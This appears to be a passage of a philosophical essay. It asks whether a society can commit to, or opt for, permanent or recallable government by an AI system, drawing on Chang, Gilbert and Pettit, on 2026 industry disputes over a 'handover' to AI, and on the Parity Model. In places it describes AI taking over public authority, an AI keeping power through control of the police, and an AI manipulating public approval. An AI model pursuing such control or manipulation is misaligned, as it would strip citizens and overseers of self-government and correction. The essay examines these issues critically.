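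Hechtlinger describes the British research in *Shahar Hechtlinger*, a podcast interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. She and her colleagues asked roughly a thousand people to report important decisions from the previous two years. Most of the decisions concerned family, relationships, work or moving house. Most people had used simple strategies, often ones that involve no trade-offs. For example, someone choosing a country to live in might first rule out everywhere far from her family, then everywhere with poor job prospects, and continue until one country is left. She doesn't have to decide how much salary would make up for seeing her parents less.

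When the researchers asked how someone else should make the same decision, most people instead recommended weighing everything up. Hechtlinger wondered in the interview whether this was a Western habit. The five-country studies suggest that it is, because the gap between practice and advice appeared only in the Western countries. Many people's belief that big decisions require elaborate calculation may therefore come more from their culture than from their experience of making them.

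Another strategy is to take the standpoint of one's future self. Hechtlinger's example is Jeff Bezos, who had a steady job when he thought of starting an internet company. He imagined himself at 80 and thought he would not regret trying but would regret not having tried, so he went ahead. The rule works well if the 80-year-old has the same values whichever option the person takes. With the utilities above, it gives the reluctant father no answer, because as an old man he would not regret his choice, whether or not he had a child.

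The same problem affects the evidence about satisfaction. People report how satisfied they are after the decision has already changed them. If they now judge it by values it gave them, many would be satisfied whatever they had chosen. The British participants had few regrets whether their strategies were simple or complex, and Hechtlinger suggests that people who can't undo a decision may persuade themselves that it was for the best. The studies are good evidence that simple strategies don't leave people unhappier, but they can't show that those strategies pick the right option by the values people had beforehand. Many of the decisions were probably not cases of opting either, since someone can change jobs or move to another town and keep much the same values.

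### Commitment and opting compared

One decision can involve both commitment and opting. Irina might find that staying and leaving are on a par by her present values, and commit herself to the political life of the new country. Ten years there might then change most of what she cares about. She could withdraw her commitment the morning after making it, but she could not undo the effects of living there for ten years.

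| | Commitment (Chang) | Opting (Ullmann-Margalit) |
|---|---|---|
| When it is possible | Given reasons leave room for the will, as when options are on a par | The options are likely to transform the chooser's beliefs and values |
| What the chooser gains | A new reason | A new rationality base |
| Must she be aware of it? | No | Yes |
| Can she take it back? | Yes, at any time | No, or only at prohibitive cost |
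| Can it be rational? | Yes, and it may give her most reason to take one option | Not in the sense of optimal, though perhaps in the sense of reasonable |
| What "drifting" means | Choosing between options on a par without committing | Making a big decision without seeing that it is big |

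## Whether a society can commit or opt

Maya's commitment and Irina's emigration are each one person's decision about her own life. Neither Chang nor Ullmann-Margalit set out to describe decisions made by groups. Supporters of the AI charter say "we", so they need some way for a whole country to commit or opt, as these philosophers thought a person could.

### Two accounts of one person

In *Hard Choices*, Chang describes commitments as "solo activities of the will" that need no recognition from anyone else. Her 2013 paper on commitments illustrates this with a stock Hollywood romance. Jill won't commit to Jack until he commits to her by resolving, on his own, that she is "the one". He does this before the wedding, where he promises to love and cherish her. Chang thinks that promise would be hollow without the private resolve behind it.

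On this account, even the partners in a couple each commit alone. They then exchange promises, which give them reasons in the ordinary way. In a footnote, Chang calls the philosophical puzzles about mutual commitments interesting but a distraction from her subject.

Ullmann-Margalit restricts opting to "big personal decisions only", the ones that determine how the individual's own life continues. This excludes a judge's decision to sentence a defendant to death and a statesman's decision to go to war. But her examples include a Nicaraguan priest who had to choose between his religious order and a post as minister of culture. His choice was about his own life, even though his decisions as minister would mainly affect other people.

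She comes closest to discussing societies in a footnote to *Big Decisions*. She points out that marrying is rare in any one life but common across a population, so institutions could offer incentives that steer people's big decisions, for instance towards legal aid work and away from corporate law. Each lawyer would still decide individually.

### The pioneers

The Zionist pioneers look like an exception. In Ullmann-Margalit's words, they set out to "create, indeed to become" the New Jews of their ideals. This was a project for a whole movement, since one settler could not build the society a New Jew would live in.

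Yet each pioneer had to decide whether to go, and could have stayed at home without stopping the others. People on the same boat might also have made different kinds of decision. One might have seen a real alternative and opted, while another felt he had no choice and so, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, converted. A third might have meant to stay for one season but never left, and so drifted.

The example is therefore best read as many personal choices with a shared aim. It helps the charter's supporters less than it seems to, because the pioneers had chosen to go, while an electorate also includes everyone who would have stayed at home.

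### Each citizen for herself

Saying that a country has committed itself might just mean that each of its citizens has. Suppose every citizen puts her will behind even-handed treatment by officials who have no friends to favour. If Chang is right, each then has a will-based reason to support the charter, and each can withdraw her commitment whenever she likes. Nobody has to know the stakes, since Chang thinks people can commit without realising it.

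"The country has committed itself" would then be like "the country has taken up running". It could be true, but only in the sense that many people in the country had each done so. If half of them lost their commitment, the country's commitment would shrink by half without anyone having decided that it should.

Opting is harder to spread across an electorate. An opter has to bring about the change by her own choice. A voter among millions chooses how to mark her ballot, but whether she will live under the charter depends almost entirely on how everyone else votes. Ullmann-Margalit excludes turning points that come from outside, such as a stock market collapse or a military draft. For a citizen who voted no, the charter comes from outside too, much like a draft. Even a citizen who voted yes would almost certainly have the same life if she had not voted.

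Each pioneer's own decision, by contrast, settled whether he went. Citizens would be in that position only if they could choose individually whether to live under AI administration, perhaps by moving to a province that had adopted it. Supporters could reply, correctly, that the voters bring about the result together, but then the citizens have to opt jointly, if they opt at all.

### A joint commitment

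The philosopher Margaret Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, explains how several people can commit themselves together. For example, Bob asks Lily to dance and she says yes. Each has openly expressed readiness to be bound with the other, and both know this. In the basic case, this is enough for their wills to bind them "as one", though Gilbert does not suppose that it creates a new centre of consciousness. Each now has the standing to demand that the other carry on, and to rebuke the other for walking off. Unless they have some special understanding, neither can cancel the commitment alone.

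People can also jointly commit to believe or value something "as a body", which means imitating a single believer or valuer through what they say and do together. Gilbert imagines that Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician. When Joe tells Betty that he is about to prove an important theorem, she must not look amazed, whatever she privately thinks of his mathematics.

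A group can have a goal that none of its members personally has. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, describes Marta and José, who are walking to the bank together. Marta secretly plans to pick a quarrel halfway so that they give up, and José plans to complain about his knee. Reaching the bank is still their collective goal, though it is neither's personal goal. By the same reasoning, a country could jointly value an AI-administered life even if no citizen valued it. Supporters who say "We will become people who value this" presumably hope that citizens will value it personally too.

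Gilbert thinks her account can cover people who have never heard of one another, and in *A Theory of Political Obligation* she treats political societies as products of joint commitment. But someone who votes against the charter hardly expresses readiness to value it. Her non-basic cases offer a possible solution. If Jane tells her husband Tom to decide where they go, and he agrees, his later decision commits them both. Citizens may likewise have shown they are ready to be bound by whatever the majority decides. Whether that gives the result authority over those who voted no, or over their descendants, is a separate question.

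Citizens who jointly commit have to know that they have committed themselves, but they need not know how much the commitment will change them. A country could jointly commit to the charter believing it was a modest reform, and its citizens would then be drifting together in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. To opt jointly, they would have to recognise that they had a real alternative and that the change would be deep and irrevocable. Most citizens would have to believe this personally, and not only "as a body", because Betty's case shows that a public belief of that kind can coexist with private disbelief.

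Citizens could withdraw only together. The recallable charter provides a procedure for this, since everyone accepts beforehand that a later vote can end the arrangement. Under the permanent charter, citizens could still agree together to stop valuing AI administration, but they would have no procedure for ending it, and the AI system would go on governing them.

Joint commitment also lacks the power that Chang claims for the individual will. Gilbert's example is Sophia, who decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. Sophia has made a mistake, because anyone who decides to do something, even on a whim, has sufficient reason to do it until she changes her mind. But Gilbert denies that Sophia makes this general fact true. Given the fact, she "only has to decide". In Chang's terms, Sophia has triggered a reason without grounding one. If joint decisions work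 in the same way, a joint commitment to the charter would give citizens a reason to stand by it once they had made the commitment, but that reason would not help show that adopting the charter had been the better choice.

### The state as an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) defines an agent as something that pursues its goals flexibly, in light of how it represents its surroundings. A simple robot that sets fallen cups and bottles upright is an agent by this definition, but a sunflower that turns towards the sun is not.

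Pettit contrasts group agents with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. The strangers act together, but the way they are organised doesn't determine what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. Churches, companies and states have procedures for working out what to do in different circumstances. An electorate that only voted on the charter would be more like the strangers, because it would settle one question and have no way to adjust its decision afterwards.

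Voters may belong to a group agent all the same, if they are part of the state. Stephanie Collins and Holly Lawford-Smith, in *We the People*, consider this question and disagree with each other. One thinks that the voters of a liberal democracy are usually part of the agent that wages its wars and signs its treaties, and the other thinks that they usually are not. They use three tests:

- **Control:** whether the whole body of voters and officials decides which options the state considers, and then selects among them.
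- **Unity:** whether its members share core goals that match the state's.
- **Influence:** whether each voter has some influence over what the state does, through its own decision-making procedure.

Both authors accept that the answer varies. Voters have a stronger claim to be part of the state when officeholders have little discretion and democracy involves real deliberation as well as counting votes. They agree that Switzerland's voters are part of its state. In the charter referendum, voters would choose whether to adopt the law, but officials might have drafted it and decided which versions to offer. If the charter passed, most of the voters' control would go to the AI system. The citizens might therefore be part of the agent that adopted the charter without being part of the agent that governed under it.

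In a group agent, an authorised voice plays the part of the will. Pettit takes the simplest version from Thomas Hobbes. The members accept a spokesperson, whose words determine what the group seeks and thinks rather than report attitudes it already had. The members must go along with this intentionally, but not necessarily willingly. Pettit compares unwilling members to workers who take a job because the alternative is starvation. A state could therefore have a value that many of its citizens resented having to serve.

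The spokesperson's power resembles the power to name a baby, which is Chang's comparison for how the will creates reasons, but the spokesperson creates only the group's attitudes. If a government declares efficiency to be the state's highest goal, the state may thereby acquire that goal, but it may still have no more reason to pursue it than before. Chang made the same objection to Bratman's policies, which she thought could not give Maya an additional reason. Pettit cannot give groups the power to create reasons, since he denies that even individuals directly control theirs. He does think that group agents can make and honour commitments, but a commitment that someone can honour or break is closer to a promise than to Maya's resolve.

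Opting fits a state surprisingly well. Pettit says that a group agent has a "kinematics", a settled way of updating its attitudes as circumstances change. Ullmann-Margalit used the same word for the ordinary updating that opting disrupts. A state that handed its elected decision-makers' work to an AI system would replace the procedure by which it forms its beliefs and goals, which is close to what she means by exchanging one rationality base for another. Under the permanent charter, the state would have no procedure for going back.

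A state can meet the awareness condition too easily. Whoever speaks for the state would have to acknowledge that there was a real alternative and that the change was irrevocable, and might do so in a single sentence of the charter's preamble. If few citizens read it, the state could opt while most of them drifted. Citizens also need not adopt the state's new priorities, since people can live for a long time under a state whose aims they dislike.

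### Officials who act for everyone

A cabinet might adopt the charter without a referendum. People say that the United States has entered into a treaty when its Senate ratifies it, and officials with the right authority could adopt a charter for their country in the same sense. Only those officials would do the willing and need to understand the stakes, and only they or their successors could withdraw, if the law still allowed it.

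Ullmann-Margalit set aside this kind of decision. A minister who signs the charter may be fully aware of how large the step is, but she is mainly transforming other people's lives. Chang's account doesn't help either, because a will-based reason belongs only to the person whose will creates it. If the minister devotes herself to even-handed administration, she may give herself a reason to support the charter, but she gives the citizens none. She can use her office to change their given reasons, for example by passing laws they have to plan their lives around.

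### Majorities that barely overlap

A referendum involves far more people than a cabinet meeting, but it may still fail to show which reason the country stands behind. Suppose the voters divide into three blocs, all of which agree that the country should adopt the charter if and only if two claims are true: that AI would govern more competently, and that competence should outweigh self-rule.

| Bloc | Share of voters | AI would govern more competently | Competence should outweigh self-rule | Adopt the charter |
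|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-rulers | 33% | Yes | No | No |
| Sceptics | 33% | No | Yes | No |
| Total saying yes | | 67% | 67% | 34% |

Every voter is consistent, but the majority's positions are inconsistent with one another. If the country votes on the charter itself, the charter loses by 66 per cent to 34. If the country votes on each claim separately and then draws the conclusion, it adopts the charter against the wishes of 66 per cent of voters. Pettit calls this a discursive dilemma. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, he points out that the ideal of deliberative democracy does not settle whether people should debate the premises and then vote on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and accept whatever follows.

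Two majorities of 67 per cent must have at least 67 + 67 − 100 = 34 per cent of the voters in common, and here the overlap is exactly 34 per cent. The overlap can be smaller when an argument rests on more claims. If the case for the charter rested on three claims, each with 67 per cent support, as few as 3 × 67 − 200 = 1 per cent of voters might accept all three.

Nearly half of the 67 per cent who think competence should outweigh self-rule are sceptics, who don't think AI would govern more competently. Their concern for competence gives them no reason to support the charter, even if a campaigner cites the 67 per cent to say that society has put its will behind competence. In Chang's sense, a person commits to a feature of an option, and the sceptics don't believe the charter offers more competent government. The self-rulers believe it does, but they care more about governing themselves.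 For both blocs the charter is the worse option, so their reasons have not run out. That leaves the enthusiasts, who make up 34 per cent. Nobody can commit to the claim that AI would govern more competently, because it is a belief about how well a system works, and people can't decide what to believe.

A landslide in favour of the charter might be just as hard to interpret. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, discusses three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the defendant's confession was forced. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the last accepts neither. A majority therefore favours a retrial, although a majority also rejects each ground for it. The charter could likewise win about 67 per cent of the vote if a third of voters wanted it only because it was even-handed and another third only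 because it was cheap. No majority would then have put its will behind either feature.

A better voting procedure will not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure that treats all voters alike and all propositions alike can turn every possible combination of consistent individual judgements into complete and consistent group judgements. Pettit argues that a group that makes many connected decisions has to "collectivise" reason, which means keeping its own judgements consistent even when some of them go against what most members think. Voting on the premises is one way to do this. The country could then give a coherent argument for the charter, though only 34 per cent of its citizens would accept the whole argument.

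Pettit can regard this as a sign that a group may have a mind of its own. The charter's supporters have less reason to welcome it, because the "we" that values competence over self-rule, and trusts AI to provide that competence, would be the state, not most of its people. Premise voting also gives people a motive to misreport their views. If the self-rulers voted against the claim about competence, even though they believe it, its support would fall from 67 to 34 per cent and the charter would fail.

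Lars Moen, in *Collectivizing Public Reason*, worries that a group in this position cannot give a reason for its decision. He defends a deliberative procedure, arguing that it gives members an incentive to share information and leads to the outcomes they find most acceptable. Suppose a public inquiry persuaded about half the sceptics, 17 per cent of all voters, that AI would govern more competently. Then 51 per cent would accept both claims, and the charter would pass with a majority behind the same argument. If the sceptics instead persuaded the self-rulers that AI would govern no better, only 34 per cent would still think it more competent, and the charter would fail under either procedure. Deliberation could produce a reason that most citizens shared, for or against the charter, but it might also leave the views of all three blocs unchanged.

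### What a country can do

Commitment in Chang's sense remains something citizens do individually. To show that a country could do it, supporters would have to show that groups can create reasons by willing them, and philosophers still dispute whether individuals can. Citizens can collectively bind themselves to one another in Gilbert's sense. This commitment is firmer than Chang's because nobody can drop it alone, but it may not change their private values.

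A state can opt, in an extended sense, by knowingly and irrevocably replacing the procedure that forms its goals. Its citizens can opt together only if they also understand how deeply the change will affect them and make the choice jointly. Citizens who voted no and never agreed to abide by the result have not opted. If officials decide alone, the citizens have neither committed nor opted.

These forms of commitment can be combined, as they are for Jack and Jill. After long deliberation, most citizens might each put their will behind the same feature of the charter, then openly bind themselves to one another to uphold it. Their joint commitment would not be hollow, because each of them would also be personally committed. The 34 per cent in the example are too few to do this for the country.

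## Committing to an AI-administered life

Suppose a whole country could commit itself to the AI charter's even-handedness, as Maya commits herself to intellectual excitement. That commitment could settle the choice between human and AI government only if citizens' given reasons had left it open, so citizens would first have to compare the two.

### Hospital waits and elections

To compare government by an AI system with government by ministers, citizens need a covering consideration. "Goodness as a way of governing this country" works if it includes both how well public services run and how much say people have over them. After months of thought, a citizen might expect the AI system to be fairer than ministers, but know she would miss being able to vote ministers out, and find neither form of government better. In this example, patients would wait 20 weeks for a hip operation under either.

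Suppose engineers improve the AI system so that waits fall by 5 per cent, to 19 weeks. That makes AI government better than it was. But a wait one week shorter hardly seems enough to decide whether a country should go on governing itself through elections, so she may still find neither better. If so, by the small-improvement argument, human and AI government were not equally good to begin with.

Next, suppose the wait falls to two weeks, and schools, courts and policing improve as much. Together, her answers to the two cases suggest how she is comparing the options.

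| Does the modest gain make AI government better? | Does the very large gain? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The two were equally good |
| No | Yes | They are on a par, unless she is just unsure or "better" is vague |
| No | No | Self-government settles the matter, or the two are incomparable |

The gain has to be an improvement in government, not only in a statistic. A hospital, for example, can shorten its recorded waits by adding patients to the list later. In a 2025 talk summarised in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang made a similar point about AI. She argued that designers wrongly assume that something easier to measure can stand in for a value across a wide range of circumstances. A hiring algorithm that looks for CVs like those of current staff, for instance, may mark down good applicants who don't resemble those staff.

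### Self-government as a right

Some citizens will answer no in both cases because they think people have a right to govern themselves. Rights often hold even when violating them would do more good overall. A surgeon, for example, may not take a healthy man's kidneys to save two patients. John Rawls held that a society may restrict basic liberties, including political ones, only for the sake of liberty and not for economic gain. If self-government has that kind of priority, then given reasons already rule out the charter, and citizens cannot reverse them by committing to even-handedness, just as the Mafioso cannot by committing to his honour.

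But people can waive many of their rights. The healthy man may donate a kidney, and a self-governing people may appoint administrators. Citizens who adopt the recallable charter arguably exercise their right to self-government, since they choose who runs the country and can choose again. If they adopted the permanent charter, they would give up that right.

People also accept limits on self-government when enough is at stake. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945 because MPs extended Parliament's life a year at a time during the war. Few people think this wronged the voters, though many would if MPs had abolished elections for good. The argument from rights is therefore strong against the permanent charter but largely inconclusive about the recallable one.

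### Much better outcomes

Other citizens will think that a large enough gain settles the matter in favour of AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) describes some people in the AI industry who think that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. They compare this to driving, which they think people should do much less, or not at all, if the statistics show that self-driving cars are safer.

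This argument is hard to dismiss, because voters who keep a worse administrator harm others as well as themselves, including children, who cannot vote. If AI government would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, a citizen who votes against it because she likes elections is asking other people to bear some of the risk for the sake of her preference.

But supporters may be crediting the handover with gains that the country could get without it, by having elected ministers take the AI system's advice. Suppose waits would fall from 20 weeks to four if ministers usually followed that advice, and to two if the system made the decisions. The handover would then save patients two weeks, not 18. To show that it would save much more, supporters would have to show that ministers would often ignore good advice. Ministers sometimes do ignore it, so supporters might be able to show this.

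The comparison with driving also leaves out the choice of goals. A passenger tells a self-driving car where to go, but a government has to choose its goals as well as how to reach them. For instance, it has to decide how much longer city patients should wait so that rural clinics can stay open, which safety statistics can't determine.

### How far parity is plausible

A citizen who rejects both of these arguments may fall in the middle row of the table. For her, living under rules she helped make and living under rules that a very capable system applies evenly are good in different ways. Neither is much better overall, and a week's difference in hospital waits wouldn't change that, but two-week waits and better courts would.

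Her position is weaker than the diner's, because the diner has tasted both desserts and nobody has lived under an AI administration. Her hesitation may therefore come from ignorance. Chang's standard is practical certainty, and *Hard Choices* concedes that it is harder to reach when the stakes are higher. Citizens who wrongly judged the recallable charter to be on a par with the present system could correct the mistake in a few years, but they would need to be much surer before adopting the permanent charter, because they couldn't reverse it.

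The permanent charter also offers less, since it provides the same services without the power to withdraw. Its supporters could say that permanence would let the AI system plan 50 years ahead and protect it from demagogues, but these are advantages only if the system goes on governing well. Parity is most plausible for the recallable charter, and only if the handover itself would bring noticeable but not enormous gains.

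### The dispute of November 2026

People in the AI industry argued publicly over a similar question in November 2026. On 25 November, citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported in the news outlet Axios that a consensus had developed among some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They thought that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI systems, meaning systems far more capable than people, and that in many cases it should.

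She also listed past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources by criteria that might derive from human values. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

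Executives at other companies had been speaking against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month, according to Castro (2026) in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Elon Musk repeated his view that people will become like "pet Labradors" to superintelligent AI, though he has also backed technology to enhance human brains. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave humanity, not robots, dominion over the Earth.

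Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he distinguished handing over governance, which he also called a terrible idea, from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, on which his view was "mixed". He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

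Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that people could reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements. But Mowshowitz thinks the AI companies have no workable alternative to a handover, and the only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

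Amodei's reply resembles the argument from rights, and the view that Mills attributes to some of his employees resembles the argument from outcomes. On either argument, given reasons settle the matter, so there is nothing left to decide by commitment. None of the people quoted argued that human and AI government might be on a par.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the industry has a "silent consensus" that AI will take over the direction of society. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus"* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports on a lecture in which he said that people share this view because they find the outcome inevitable, not because they agree it is good, and urged his audience to reject it. The lecture later became an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball 2026), which he presents as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's. If Ball is right about his colleagues,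 many of them have not committed to a handover. Even if a handover is inevitable, that is a reason to prepare for it, as people would for a flood, and doesn't count in its favour.

Some people favour something like the permanent charter. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, meaning it had the right values, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would consent to it.

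### Whether deciding can produce valuing

If the recallable charter is on a par with the present system, and the country commits to the charter's even-handedness, citizens might have most reason to adopt it. But its supporters also said, "We will become people who value this," and that does not follow from Chang's account. *Hard Choices* lists valuing among the attitudes that differ from commitment. Just as a man can be committed to his morning exercises without wanting to do them, citizens could be committed to the charter and feel nothing for it.

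Citizens might still have reason to value an AI-administered life. If the AI system would treat a minister's cousin like anyone else, that is a reason to value its administration, as a painting's beauty is a reason to admire the painting. If Chang is right, citizens who committed to this impartiality would have a further reason to care about it. If discontented citizens would riot, everyone has a reason to wish that people valued the charter, and perhaps to encourage them to. But the threat of riots doesn't show that there is anything in the charter to value, just as a bribe for admiring a bad painting doesn't show that there is anything in the painting to admire.

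People can also come to value something gradually, through their own efforts. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration in her 2018 book of that name. Her best-known example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love music that does not yet mean much to her. The student can't fully explain what is good about the music, since that is what she hopes to learn. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a value she grasps only in part. She knows these reasons are inadequate and expects to understand better ones later, so she would fail by her own standard if she stopped at her present understanding.

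Callard offers aspiration partly to answer puzzles about choices that transform people. On her view, someone who becomes a parent learns a parent's values over years, both before and after deciding to have a child, and guides much of that process herself. Aspiration fits the charter's supporters better than commitment does, because they admit that they don't yet value what they are voting for.

It is less clear what citizens would do to learn. The music student listens more closely and compares performances, but someone under a good AI administration may notice mainly that her permit arrives on time. To aspire to value this way of living, citizens would need something to practise, such as attending hearings where the system explains its budgets, or challenging its rulings and studying the replies. They would also need to be able to stop if they failed to come to value it, as the student may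 stop attending if she finds the music dull after a year of listening. Citizens could do this under the recallable charter but not under the permanent one.

Citizens might also come to value AI administration without learning anything about it. They could grow used to it, forget what elections were like, or lower their hopes to match what they can have. Jon Elster compared this last process to the fox in the fable who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. An AI system that influences what people read could produce approval more directly. In all these cases citizens would value the charter, but the way they came to value it would be no evidence that it was worth valuing.

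A survey taken ten years after the vote might find 80 per cent approval without showing whether it came from aspiration or habit. Follow-up questions would help. People who had learned to value the system should be able to say what they now see in it that they once missed, and they should approve of it less if the system began to favour the rich. They should also still approve after finding out how they had formed their opinion. The distinction isn't sharp, because the music student's taste comes partly from hearing the same symphony 20 times.

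### Giving up the power to commit

*Hard Choices* describes parity as the point at which we "come into our own as self-governing agents", because there we can create reasons for ourselves. A country that hands its public decisions to AI will still face many choices between options on a par, but its citizens will no longer resolve them. By committing to this arrangement, citizens would be using their power to commit in order to give up using it in public decisions.

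Critics can call this self-defeating. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made a similar charge against people who sell themselves into slavery. He argued that others usually respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, but someone who sells himself gives up that liberty in a single act, and so defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

The obvious reply is that people do commit themselves to lives of obedience, and others often admire them for it. Under the sixth-century *Rule of St Benedict*, a newcomer to a monastery spends a year there and hears the whole Rule read three times. He may leave after any reading, but if he stays, he promises to obey. It would be strange to say that he has contradicted himself. People can also use other powers to give those powers up, as a king does when he abdicates.

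Whether a commitment defeats itself depends on what the person commits to. If a citizen supports the permanent charter because it would express the will of the people, her commitment defeats itself, since the people's will would never count again under it. A citizen who supports the charter for its even-handedness avoids this problem, because even-handed treatment can continue without elections. She can also still make commitments in the rest of her life, such as choosing a career or a husband.

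The monk differs from her, however. He goes on obeying, and while his commitment lasts he puts his will behind obedience every day. If his commitment fails, his vow may keep him in the monastery, but the vow is a promise, and the Catholic Church can release him from it. On Chang's account, his original commitment couldn't hold him there, and he never has to rely on it to do so.

On Chang's account, a person cannot give up the power to commit by committing. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed the parallel question of whether a sovereign parliament can bind its successors. If parliament's power is "continuing", each new parliament can repeal whatever an earlier one enacted, so none can bind the next. A parliament with "self-embracing" power can limit its successors, which then have less power than it had. The will, as Chang describes it, has continuing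 power, so a person can later withdraw from any commitment she makes.

The recallable charter suits this kind of will. While citizens stand behind even-handed administration, they have a will-based reason to keep the charter. If they stop, they lose that reason, and they can vote to end the charter if their other reasons no longer favour it. Withdrawing may be expensive because the country would have to rehire and train officials, but Chang allows that commitments can have exit costs.

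Under the permanent charter, citizens could withdraw their commitment just as easily, perhaps on the day after the referendum, but the AI system would go on governing them. Something other than their commitment would have to keep it in power, such as a constitutional court, a treaty, the loss of anyone who knew how to run a ministry, or the system's own control of the police. Some of these might give citizens new reasons to comply, and others would leave them without a choice. Even if their commitment had once made the permanent charter the better option, it could not justify keeping them under the charter after they had withdrawn it.

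### Returning hard choices to people

Chang's own proposal for AI stops short of full delegation. She leads a project at Oxford to develop the Parity Model. According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, an AI system based on this model would detect when options are on a par and return the choice to people. They would work out which values matter most to them and commit to an option, which would help shape the system's future decisions. The project focuses on recruitment, where a system would pass hard cases to the hiring committee. Chang thinks the approach could also matter in politics and governance.

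The budget choice between city hospitals and rural clinics shows what she wants to change. Suppose an AI system scores two budgets out of 10 on each aim, then adds the scores using weights its engineers have set.

| | Hospital waits | Rural clinics | Total if waits count for 60% | Total if waits count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital budget | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Clinic budget | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

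The system recommends the hospital budget with the first set of weights and the clinic budget with the second. If waits count for exactly four-sevenths of the total weight, about 57 per cent, the totals are the same, so the system treats the budgets as equal. It would then recommend whichever budget was improved even slightly. No weights can put the budgets on a par, because one total can only be higher than, lower than or the same as another. The engineers who set the weights have settled a political question, perhaps without noticing.

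The philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the main alternative, Pareto optimisation, doesn't solve this either. It discards any option that another option beats on one aim without losing on any other, and leaves people to choose from the rest. Both budgets would remain. But if one budget halved hospital waits and another kept a single clinic from closing an hour early on Fridays, those would both remain too, although hardly anyone would find it hard to choose between them. The method doesn't identify which of the remaining choices need people's attention.

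If designers could solve that problem, AI under the Parity Model could still decide wherever one option was clearly better and pick wherever two were equal. Citizens could live an AI-administered life in which AI made most public decisions and people kept the hard ones. They could not hand over every decision, because someone would have to receive the choices the system returned. The permanent charter gives no citizen the authority to receive them.

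Chang rejects a possible defense of full delegation, in which the system predicts what people would commit to and acts on the prediction. Cheng reports her view that machines can predict how people would commit but cannot commit for them, and that human and machine values will diverge if people never make the commitments themselves. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang*, she compares the situation to letting one's parents decide everything. The parents might choose a good career and spouse for their daughter, but she would become their version of herself.

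This objection depends on Chang's view of reasons. If she is right, an accurate prediction can't replace a commitment, because the will-based reason doesn't exist until someone creates it by committing. For Raz, both budgets are eligible, so a system could choose either without making a mistake. He could still object that citizens had lost their part in choosing, but not that the system had overlooked a reason.

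The number of decisions is a more practical difficulty. If an administration made a million decisions a day and one in a thousand was hard, it would return a thousand choices to people every day. Kangyu Wang thinks keeping a human in the loop is insufficient in many settings. A self-driving car's software, for example, has to balance safety against comfort and progress at every step of a journey.

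People can reduce the number of decisions they have to make by setting rules instead of deciding each case. Wang describes a study of how American hospitals might share donated livers. If livers can travel further, the sickest patients have a better chance of getting one wherever they live, but long journeys can damage the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, some of which ranked patients by urgency minus a penalty for distance. Once somebody sets the penalty, a computer can rank every patient. The researchers identified the policies that no other policy beat on every measure and left the choice among them to policymakers. By Amodei's distinction, ranking the patients is a task and setting the penalty is part of governing.

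A rule of this kind can outlast the commitment behind it. The people who set the penalty may change their minds within a year, or leave office, but the computer will keep applying it. A system that followed Chang's account closely would have to check from time to time whether anyone was still committed to the rule.

Her project is far from producing a system that could do this for a country. Oxford describes it as a one-year initiative that uses simplified "toy" models. The abstract of her August 2026 McCusker Institute lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and Value Alignment*, mentions progress on both symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, and systems built on large language models.

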